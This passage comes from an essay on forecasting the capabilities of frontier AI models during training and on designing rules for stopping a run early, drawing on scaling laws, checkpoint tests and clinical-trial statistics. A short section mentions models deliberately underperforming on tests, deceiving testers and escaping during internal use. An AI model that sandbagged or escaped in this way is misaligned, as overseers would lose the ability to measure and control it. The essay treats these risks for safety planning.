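so a recipe with twice the total gain and, if B is 1, twice the C_mid produces nearly the same curve. Suppose that two recipes start at 20%, one with a limit of 50% and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours, the other with a limit of 80% and a C_mid of 20,000. After 500 GPU-hours both models succeed in about 21% of attempts, and no realistic test could tell them apart. After 100,000 they succeed in 47% and 70%.

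Some of the recipe variants that Khatri and colleagues tried were unstable and broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the extended curves matched longer training only for the stable ones. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a math competition, rose steadily too, but that doesn't show that the curve would predict how well a model conducts research or breaks into computers.

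Forecasts across larger increases in compute seem possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, for agents learning the computer games Starpilot and Craftax. Here too, the choice of score mattered, because an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, was much easier to predict than the average number of points. But these agents were not language models, and in Craftax the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

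A forecaster also has to guess how much reinforcement learning the developer will do. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The AECI rose by 6.5 points over the same step. The first large increase may have a bigger effect than later ones. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that the yearly ECI gain of each company's best models has roughly doubled just once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic, and suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes. The data are sparse and noisy, and METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. But if nostalgebraist is right, a trend fitted to a company that has not yet scaled up reinforcement learning will badly underestimate its next models.

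### Judging a base model by what it could become

Once the base model exists, the developer can fine-tune it on written example answers and test it before running reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that the score on such a test does not always predict the score after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Mistral models on more examples raised their scores both before and after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 models, it substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but left the score afterward unchanged.

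Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, is often a better guide. Suppose that two base models each succeed in 1% of all attempts. The first has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the second always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@100 is 63% for the first model and 1% for the second. Reinforcement learning can therefore build on successful attempts at almost every problem with the first model, but has hardly any new successes to reward with the second.

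*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from early in pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that found pass@k at large k, along with the loss on held-out examples, more informative than scores after fine-tuning. It also cites a warning that the answers of checkpoints trained for too long become too similar, which leaves fewer different attempts to choose from during reinforcement learning.

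Pretraining loss also helps predict scores after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave the same amount of reinforcement learning to models of different sizes, pretrained on different amounts of text. Models with a lower loss consistently ended up with higher scores. This relation became more regular with more reinforcement learning, and the loss predicted scores after a lot of it better than scores before any. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

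This is compatible with Kaplan's figures, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had very different post-training. When post-training is the same, a model with a lower pretraining loss ends up better. A developer could therefore apply the planned post-training to a series of small models, fit their final scores to both the loss and the reinforcement learning compute, and extrapolate to the large model. None of these studies did this for a leading model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* made this comparison on one benchmark of medium difficulty, and most of its runs ended early on the S-curve, where the curve's upper limit is hard to estimate.

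### Why the loss bent and the indices didn't

OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on December 5, which the Swedish news site Techkoll reported the next day in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models differ in how much they gain from writing more output before they answer, as well as in how well they predict each token. The benchmarks behind both indices let models use output flexibly, so getting better at using it can raise their scores while the loss barely changes.

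In a hypothetical example, an index rises by 16 points a year, with 2 points coming from lower loss and 14 from better use of output. If the company shifted its effort and reversed that split, the loss would fall about seven times as fast, but the index would still rise by 16 points a year.

METR's note offers this only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation's weak point is that the two kinds of progress have to offset each other closely, or the indices would have bent too. That could happen if a company moves a fixed pool of staff and chips from one to the other, which would fit gw's account of OpenAI's research backlog. METR could test the idea by running old and new models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output. If the explanation is right, the scores should show a bend like the one in the loss.

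Whatever the cause, the number of index points gained for a given drop in loss has not been stable. A forecaster who had estimated this ratio from OpenAI's models of 2022 to 2025, when loss hardly fell and scores rose quickly, would have expected the indices to climb about seven times as fast in 2026. A forecaster who estimates it from the 2026 models may instead predict too little improvement, and treat small changes in loss as harmless just before another advance in post-training.

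### What the forecast has to fix

A forecast of the finished model's score therefore holds only for a specified kind of post-training. The developer has to state the test conditions, the base model, the tasks it will practice on, and the reinforcement learning recipe and compute, including any next-token prediction mixed into that stage. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a company under a limit on pretraining could move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the base model's loss would not reflect it.

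These gains can grow after the run unless the developer commits to leaving the model alone, because the developer still has the base model and can apply a better post-training recipe to it at any time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They don't estimate how likely this is, but a forecast that covers only new pretraining runs would miss it.

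Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how soon a forecast can go out of date. Suppose a finished model scores 175 under a ceiling of 180. If repeated post-training raises its score as fast as scores have risen among open models with equal loss, it will reach the ceiling in about nine months, or between seven and twelve and a half months across the estimate's interval. The developer would have to forecast the score again before each new round of post-training, even if the base model is a year old.

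## Testing checkpoints while the run is under way

Once a run has started, a developer can measure part of what it previously had to predict. Testers save a checkpoint, briefly post-train it so that it can attempt tasks, and test it. They use the results to update the forecast for the end of the run, and someone with the authority to stop the run decides whether to continue. The checkpoint has the same size and recipe as the finished model, so the forecast no longer has to extend over a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in compute. Halfway through pretraining, the forecast has to cover only the second half of the data and the post-training still to come.

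A single measurement during training can settle a question that the small runs left open. For Chinchilla, the original constants predict a loss of about 1.97 halfway through the 1.4 trillion tokens and 1.94 at the end. The refitted constants predict about 2.00 halfway and 1.97 at the end. A team that measured 1.97 at the halfway point would have good reason to trust the original constants and to expect a stronger model, with a final loss of 1.94 rather than 1.97.

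Forecasters can combine a checkpoint's results with the forecast they made before the run. Suppose the earlier forecast was 172 on the capability index, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the forecast from the checkpoint alone is 177, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two errors are independent, forecasters can weight each figure by the inverse of its variance, which gives 175.6 with a standard deviation of 4.2. The central forecast rises by 3.6 points, but the chance of exceeding a ceiling of 180 falls slightly, from 16% to 15%, because the combined forecast is more precise. In practice the errors are correlated, since both forecasts depend on the same guess about post-training, so the combined forecast is less precise than this calculation suggests.

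### Why a raw checkpoint understates the finished model

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers keep it fairly high for much of the run, which makes learning fast but leaves the weights jumping around good values instead of settling on them. When developers lower it towards the end, the weights settle and the loss drops noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of the run was saved before this drop, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to stop there.

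A cool-down run corrects for the checkpoint's high learning rate. The developer trains a copy of the checkpoint for a short time while lowering the learning rate almost to zero, then tests the copy. The main run continues from the original checkpoint at the high learning rate. The scaling law predicts the loss of a model whose run was planned for this amount of data, and the cooled copy's loss should be close to that.

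Without the cool-down, the Chinchilla measurement could mislead the team. If the high learning rate adds 0.02 to the loss (an invented figure), the raw checkpoint at the halfway point has a loss of about 1.99. The team would conclude that the refitted constants were right and expect a weaker model than training would produce.

If each cool-down uses a tenth as much data as the model has seen so far, running them after 25%, 50% and 75% of the data adds 15% to the compute for pretraining. Cool-downs also can't show the effect of text that the model hasn't seen yet. Developers often save some of their best data for the last stage, and a stage that included records of agents at work more than doubled one Tencent model's success rate on software repairs. A cool-down on the planned final mixture would capture part of such a gain.

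Even a cooled checkpoint is only a base model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, testing an early model on a benchmark may be of little use before fine-tuning. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can also score low on a test of a skill it has, so some developers keep versions for testing that rarely refuse. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required at least basic fine-tuning for thorough tests, so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

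A short round of post-training still misses most of the gain from a long one. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) accepted this for the time being and relied on a safety buffer to cover the gap, but said it might switch to full fine-tuning of mid-run models at higher levels of danger. In its tests of autonomous work, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance of passing the task, and one that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 40% chance.

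A developer could also estimate the missing gain from its previous model. If short post-training brought that model to 160 on the index and full post-training brought it to 172, the developer can add 12 points to the new checkpoint's score. This assumes the post-training recipe stays the same. If the recipe has improved, the estimate will be too low.

### How much a model can change between two tests

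The table applies the Chinchilla formula and the invented S-curve for a four-option benchmark to checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model. It leaves out the effect of the learning rate, as if the developer had cooled down every checkpoint perfectly.

| Share of the data seen | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.014 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.972 | 48% |
| 75% | 1.950 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.942 | 75% |
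| 100% | 1.937 | 79% |

(With the final loss rounded to 1.94, the same curve gives 76%.)

If the ceiling is 60%, the halfway checkpoint looks safe at 12 points below it, but the finished model is 19 points above it. Although the loss falls by only 0.035 in the second half of the run, the S-curve is steepest there. The model crosses the ceiling after about 65% of the data. A developer that tests after every quarter of the run won't detect this until the 75% checkpoint, which scores 67%.

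Near the ceiling, the score rises by about 0.7 points for every 1% of the data. To catch the model within 2 points of the ceiling by testing alone, the developer would have to test about every 3% of the run. A cool-down at that stage that used a tenth as much data as the model had already seen would take twice as much compute as the training between two tests.

Testing also takes time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take a few days, and that closer tests of dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks. Two weeks is 14% of a 100-day run. If the developer saves a checkpoint after 60% of the data and keeps training during two weeks of tests, then by the time the testers report the checkpoint's score of 56%, the model will have seen 74% of the data and would score 66%.

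The developer can pause the run while it waits for test results, but this leaves very expensive chips idle. It is cheaper to track a simple measure continuously, such as the loss on scientific text or the score on a quick benchmark, and start thorough tests early if the measure departs from the pattern of earlier models. Some companies have begun to build dashboards for this. The Forum's report also describes tests with graded difficulty or partial credit, which can detect progress on a hard task before the model can complete it.

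The developer has to act on a forecast no matter how often it tests. In this example, the correct decision at the halfway point depends on knowing that a score of 48% will rise to 79%.

### Forecasting the end of a run from its early part

Choshen and colleagues found that checkpoints from the middle of small runs make loss forecasts more accurate. Less is known about forecasting test scores this way. The most direct evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from the whole run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* fitted curves to the checkpoints up to step 80,000, less than 6% of the way through, and predicted the scores at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

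Curves based on the number of training steps missed by 5.5 points on average, and those based on the loss on web text missed by 5.9. Curves based on a proxy metric, which measures how well the model follows an expert's solution, missed by only 2.4. That is a good result for a forecast made when only 6% of the compute had been used, and a developer that stopped the run at that point would waste little compute.

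The average hides large differences between benchmarks. The proxy metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on training steps was almost exactly right. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well (R² above 0.9), so a forecaster looking only at those fits would have had little reason to prefer one. But the curve based on loss predicted a score 9 points too high.

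The metrics themselves moved very evenly along the run. They followed the curve

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c),

where t is the number of training steps and a, b and c come from the fit. On six harder reasoning benchmarks, checkpoints from the first quarter of the run predicted the final value of the metric with an average error of 3% of its range. During the post-training of a reasoning version of the same model, the error was 3.8% when the compute nearly doubled.

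These last figures are for the metric, not the score, and the researchers forecast scores only on easier tests. They used one modest-sized model and didn't try agent tasks. They also haven't checked how much the result depends on choices such as where the early part of the run ends. A ceiling on the ability to do research or break into computers would depend on types of tests whose results nobody has yet forecast this way.

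Developers are also cautious about the much shorter extrapolation from a late checkpoint to the final model. Some have tried to test such a checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small. The Frontier Model Forum calls these techniques "not yet reliable" and says that developers therefore make conservative assumptions about how much a model may still change.

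### Test intervals in effective compute

Three leading companies once planned to space their tests by effective compute, which adjusts compute for improvements in the recipe.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in compute, including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework of December 2023, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised tests at every twofold increase during training runs. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it was aiming to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase in compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This agrees with the Chinchilla rule, under which data grows in proportion to model size, so size grows with the square root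 of compute, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

Within one run, compute grows in step with the data. Counting plain compute, a test under each schedule could fall as early as this, with no other before the end of the run:

| Interval | Share of the data at the last test | Score at that test | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 48% | 79% |
| Fourfold | 25% | 29% | 79% |
| Sixfold | 17% | 26% | 79% |

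Anthropic meant its safety buffer to keep a model from becoming dangerous before testers could catch it. The alarm was supposed to go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm threshold at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. Its effective compute can then still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while the testers work. If testers found that a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

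The arithmetic is sound, but the alarm is difficult to set. With the example's ceiling of 60%, a buffer of six would set off the alarm at a score of 25.2%, and guessing gives 25%. No practical test could detect the difference. Testers would need another measure that already changes at that stage, and would have to know which value corresponds to a sixfold distance from the ceiling.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change test results. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The company kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly or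 improve their methods. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than the next fourfold step.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version requires a public risk report every three to six months instead of setting an interval in effective compute. The reports cover publicly released models, as well as internal models that Anthropic uses and considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. They don't cover a model that is still in training and not yet in use, so a ceiling on what a company may train would need an earlier test.

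In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* shifted the emphasis to tests that the company can run more often, because advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level of danger needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. OpenAI can apply the rule for the Critical level only if it tests models before they are finished.

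Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The company writes in it that its approach may change as it learns more about the projected capabilities of future models. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the changes but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

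### Why a fixed multiple leaves gaps

A company that measures effective compute only by counting operations misses improvements in the training recipe. For example, a run with 1.5 times the operations and a recipe three times as efficient has 4.5 times the effective compute. The fourfold rule therefore requires a test, but a company looking only at operations would think the next one was a long way off.

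Anthropic's first policy suggested tracking the loss instead, which reflects improvements in pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, so a schedule based on loss would not have triggered a new test between them. The companies added tests at calendar intervals to cover such gains. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it counted months because it had no metric for these gains.

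Fixed calendar intervals between tests fail when progress speeds up. On the two lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's models, loss fell by 0.011 every six months before February 2026 and now falls by 0.078 every six months. To keep the change between tests as small as before, OpenAI would have to shorten a six-month interval to about 26 days. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a thorough assessment and the decision after it, so at that pace the next test would be due before the last one was finished.

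The developer could instead use the forecast to schedule each test, running the next one when the upper end of the prediction interval reaches the ceiling. Tests would then be rare while the model was far below the ceiling and frequent near it. The schedule would also adjust to faster progress, provided that the forecasters noticed it in time.

### Models that hold back and tests that go wrong

A test measures what a model does, which may be less than it can do. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet regard deliberate underperformance as a significant risk, but thought future models might recognize a test and behave deceptively. Some developers have begun to cross-check a model's answers or analyze its reasoning for signs of this. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason to test more thoroughly, because the test may be badly set up or the model may be holding back. If a model began to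 hold back partway through a run, its scores could level off while its ability kept rising, and the forecast for the finished model would be too low.

Testing a capable agent can also cause the harm that a ceiling is meant to prevent. The Forum's report warns that an autonomous model might do things nobody anticipated, even in a controlled setting. The first version of Anthropic's policy listed a model's escape during internal use as a risk of merely possessing a powerful model. Isolation needs to be especially strict for a checkpoint that has not yet had the finished model's safety training and that testers have trained to use tools and refuse as little as possible.

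## Writing a rule for stopping a run early

Halfway through a large training run, the people in charge have strong reasons not to act on a worrying test result. They have already spent much of the money, and a competitor may be only a few months behind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have a strong incentive to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand can prevent this. A stopping rule applies this idea to a training run by specifying in advance which measurement or forecast will end or suspend it.

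### What the rule has to fix in advance

Medical researchers have long written rules for ending a trial early if a treatment clearly works or clearly does harm. But Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complained in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that many trial protocols leave these rules vague or omit them. A rule for stopping a training run needs at least eight parts, filled in here for a fictional developer.

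| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Index score of the finished system, after post-training and with its tools, on a frozen version of the index |
| Ceiling | 180 |
| Tolerated chance of crossing it | 5% per run |
| Forecasting method and its tested error | A fit to small models, later combined with checkpoint results; standard error of 4 points before the run and 2 points halfway |
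| Times of testing | Before the run, halfway through it and before each round of post-training |
| Who decides | A safety officer who doesn't report to the training team |
| Saved weights after a stop | Locked away, with no further training |
| What permits resumption | A new forecast within the 5% limit, or a higher ceiling |

The developer could have chosen a quantity that is easier to predict, such as compute. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out runs that need closer study, because it is a poor guide to risk. Ideally they would limit the risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but they consider estimates of it too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They therefore recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, including pauses. Most AI companies already work this way, according to *Open Problems in Frontier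 AI Risk Management* (2026), which notes that capability is then a proxy for a risk that nobody has stated directly.

### A 5% rule at work

Suppose that the forecast errors follow a bell curve and that the first plan gives a forecast of 178, with a standard error of 4. The ceiling is only half a standard error above the forecast, so the chance of crossing it is about 31%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the forecast has to lie 1.645 standard errors below the ceiling:

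highest permitted forecast = 180 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 173.4.

The difference of 6.6 points is the safety margin. The developer shrinks the planned model until the forecast is 173.4 and starts the run.

Halfway through, the checkpoint results are better than expected. The new forecast is 177, with a standard error of 2, which makes the chance of crossing about 7%. The smaller standard error raises the highest permitted forecast to 176.7, but 177 is still above it, so the run stops.

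The developer has stopped a very expensive run over 0.3 points. A forecaster could have kept it going by lowering the forecast to 176.7 or by putting the standard error at 1.8 instead of 2. Koessler and colleagues concede that fixed thresholds increase the incentive to produce low estimates. The rule therefore has to include the forecasting method and its error, and someone outside the training team should apply them.

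According to the Frontier Model Forum, most leading developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the assessors from the person who makes the final decision. Some developers write down their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment begins. The Forum cautions that this can be undesirable in such a young field, because testers often discover a test's flaws only while running it. A developer could let testers correct a flawed test during the run but require an outside reviewer to approve any correction that lowers the forecast.

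Limiting the risk of each run doesn't limit the total risk across runs. If ten runs each have a 5% chance of crossing and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is about 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% would mean tolerating about 0.5% per run, which would lower the highest permitted forecast before a run to 169.7. Errors that all runs share, such as an outdated estimate of the gain from post-training, make the chance of at least one crossing smaller than 40%. But if such an error causes one crossing, it will probably cause several.

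### Missed crossings and false alarms

A rule can fail by continuing a run that then crosses the ceiling, or by stopping a run that would have stayed below it. The table shows how the halfway test trades one error against the other for runs that start with a forecast of 173.4, assuming that both forecasts are as accurate as the developer thinks and that no run crosses the ceiling before the halfway point.

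| Stop halfway if the chance of crossing exceeds | Runs stopped | Runs stopped needlessly | Runs that cross the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halfway test | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 5% | 17% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 29% | 24% | 0.07% |

With the 5% limit, the test prevents more than nine tenths of the crossings, but nearly three quarters of the runs it stops would have stayed under the ceiling. The developer can improve both numbers at once only by forecasting better.

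How strict the limit should be depends on what the two errors cost. Stopping is worthwhile if the expected cost of continuing is higher, which gives

tolerated chance of crossing = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing).

A limit of 5% is therefore right if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a needless stop.

| A missed crossing is worse by a factor of | Tolerated chance | Highest forecast, error of 4 | Highest forecast, error of 2 |
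|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 180.0 | 180.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 176.6 | 178.3 |
| 19 | 5% | 173.4 | 176.7 |
| 99 | 1% | 170.7 | 175.3 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 167.6 | 173.8 |

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, people who disagree tenfold about how much worse it is to exceed the ceiling than to stop a run needlessly will still set fairly similar limits on the forecast. Raising that factor from 99 to 999 lowers the highest permitted forecast by only about 3 points, while halving the forecast error at a factor of 99 raises it by almost 5.

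Stopping a run and missing a crossing also affect the company and the public differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The delay gives an idea of what a company loses by waiting, though no capability forecast triggered it. The company's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated from a model of AI progress that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thought this estimate slightly too low. If Amodei and Lifland are both right, the company loses a good part of its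 lead while the rest of the world waits a few days longer for the benefits of AI. But most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tolerate a higher chance of crossing than the public would want.

Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries base their limits on the harm itself. American aviation rules tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. 5% is far higher than these figures, but it is the chance of crossing a ceiling, which need not lead to a disaster. If society accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per run, the tolerated chance of crossing would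 be 1% if one crossing in 100 led to a disaster, and 10% if one in 1,000 did.

Nobody has a sound estimate of how often a crossing would lead to disaster, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it. They note that many industries use two limits. An activity is unacceptable above the upper limit, and between the two the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. With limits of 1% and 5%, the invented developer could start any run with a forecast up to 170.7. Between 170.7 and 173.4, it would first have to do what it reasonably could to reduce the risk, such as training more small models to lower the forecast error.

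### Testing more than once

Repeated testing is a well-studied problem in clinical trials. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring that a treatment works when it doesn't, but every look at the data before the trial ends is another opportunity to make this mistake. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that two looks without adjustment raised the error rate above 8%, and four raised it above 11%.

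Statisticians respond by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best-known methods for a trial with five evenly spaced looks. Each method sets a threshold for the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Pocock's method stops the trial at any look if p is below about 0.016. Peto's method requires p to be below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming method sets an extremely strict threshold at the start, when the data are least stable, and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last look.

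A developer that copied these strict early boundaries would avoid many of the needless stops that come from testing a training run repeatedly. But it would also let more runs continue that later cross the ceiling, as in the row of the table where the developer stops only if the chance exceeds 50%. If missing a crossing is the worse error, the developer should accept the extra false alarms and stop on weaker evidence.

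Trials take the same approach to harm. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* states that stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit, because patients' safety comes first. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and two other treatments required a result at least 4.33 standard errors from no effect to stop for benefit at the first look. Chance alone would produce such a result in that direction in about one in 130,000 trials. Stopping for harm required only 2.37 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in about one in 110 trials.

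The rule still needs an adjustment if the developer can repeat a test to get permission to continue. If a planned model would score exactly 180, a forecast with a standard error of 4 has a 5% chance of coming out at 173.4 or lower and clearing the model. If the developer makes five independent forecasts and needs only one to pass, the chance rises to 23%. To keep it at 5%, the developer would have to lower the limit for each forecast from 173.4 to 170.7. Alternatively, the developer can pool all five forecasts. Tests that can only stop a run, and never overrule an earlier stop, don't create this problem.

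Trials also use futility analysis to decide whether to stop early, and this resembles a capability forecast more closely. Statisticians calculate how likely the trial is to succeed if it continues to the end, and typically consider stopping if the chance is below 10 to 20%. Ciolino and colleagues explain that the result depends on what one assumes about the patients who haven't enrolled yet. The remaining data might show the effect originally expected, the effect seen so far, or no effect. A developer could likewise calculate the final score if the run returns to its planned curve, if it continues on the observed one, and if progress speeds up, then apply the 5% limit to the highest of the three.

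Ciolino and colleagues advise against making trial boundaries binding, because the monitoring board should consider all the evidence. Koessler and colleagues say much the same about risk thresholds. But such a board is independent of the team running the trial, while an AI company's decision-makers usually profit from continuing. A one-sided rule would preserve most of the decision-makers' room for judgment, because the safety officer could still stop a run that the rule permits but couldn't continue one that it stops.

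### Why stopped runs teach so little

Ciolino and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots in stroke patients. The trial stopped early because interim results showed a benefit, after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed their follow-up. By then 221 had enrolled. Including all of them provided a small check on the decision to stop, and the estimated effect hardly changed (the odds ratio went from 2.24 to 2.28).

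A stopped training run provides no such check. If the developer stops a run because its forecast is 177, nobody learns whether the model would have scored 174 or 181. The runs that finish are also a biased sample. A run is more likely to pass the rule when its forecast is too low, so finished models will tend to beat their forecasts even if the method is unbiased over all planned runs. Forecasts that are too high mostly lead to stops, so most are never checked against a result. A developer could therefore apply a rule that is far too strict for years without finding out.

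Testing the rule directly would take too many runs. A developer trains only a few large models a year, and it would need 59 runs at the limit with no crossings to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs cross the ceiling.

It can instead estimate its errors on runs well below the ceiling. For example, it could set an imaginary ceiling of 165, record what the rule would have decided about each run, and still complete every run that is safely below 180. This would show both missed crossings and false alarms. It could also test its method on old models whose results it already knows, much as Pimpale and colleagues did for the industry as a whole.

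These records still may not apply near the real ceiling, where the curve has not been fitted to any data. If the standard error there is 6 instead of 4, a forecast of 173.4 means a 14% chance of crossing the ceiling. If the standard error stays at 4 but the forecasts are consistently 2 points too low, the chance is 13%. Past forecasts give reason to expect underestimates.

Having few past runs widens the margin even if nothing changes near the ceiling. A standard error based on five earlier forecasts is itself uncertain. Allowing for this lowers the highest permitted forecast from 173.4 to 171.9 under a 5% rule and from 170.7 to 166.5 under a 1% rule.

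The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters most for the strictest rules. Suppose the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values, scaled to the same standard deviation. A margin set for a 5% chance of crossing would then give only about 3%, but a margin set for 0.1% would give 0.6%, six times the intended chance. Someone who wants to tolerate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing should therefore not rely on the 167.6 in the table.

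Even a finished model's score is uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends 4.4 points above the central score, which alone corresponds to a standard error of about 2.7. The invented developer's halfway error of 2 points is therefore reasonable only if the ceiling applies to the central score. Better tests would narrow the range, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that benchmarks able to provide upper bounds on risk are running out. It observes that the leading companies justify their releases partly by such bounds.

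### The weights after a stop

Stopping a run leaves a usable checkpoint. If the developer stops after 60% of the planned compute, anyone who gets the checkpoint and the recipe needs only the other 40% to finish the model. They may not even need that compute, because post-training keeps improving. At the rate Ivanov found for open models with equal loss, a stopped model that would score 172 with today's post-training would score 180 with the post-training available in about 14 months.

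The rule therefore has to cover what happens to every saved copy of the model. Deleting them all is the safest choice, but the developer then loses the entire run if the alarm was false. Locking them away lets the developer resume the run later, but the copies could still be stolen.

The developer can also finish a weaker model by lowering the learning rate from the stopping point and post-training the result. This model needs a separate forecast that accounts for all the post-training it will ever receive. If the weaker model is worth selling, the developer recovers much of its investment, so a false alarm costs less. The formula above then gives a lower tolerated chance of crossing the ceiling.

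Whether a run resumes should depend on something the developer can't get merely by waiting, such as better evidence. Suppose the developer trains more small models during the suspension and this reduces the standard error from 2 to 1.5. If the forecast is still 177, the chance of crossing falls to about 2% and the run can continue. If the forecast has risen to 178, the chance is 9% and the run stays stopped.

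The other possibility is to raise the ceiling once the developer can handle a more capable model. Pachocki's common limits would work this way. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would have to define such a milestone as carefully as the ceiling, or a company with idle chips will be tempted to decide that it has reached the milestone when it hasn't.

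### How far below the ceiling to stop

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues for slowing down long before the danger point. The essay compares waiting to planning to brake just before a cliff when the brakes may be weaker than expected. It criticizes a different plan, in which auditors block a model unless the company can show that it is safe, but its reasons also apply to ceilings. Thieves who steal a nearly dangerous model, or the recipe for one, could push it over the limit themselves. A promise to stop later is also less credible than stopping now, and a surprise pause leaves other countries little time to agree to pause too.

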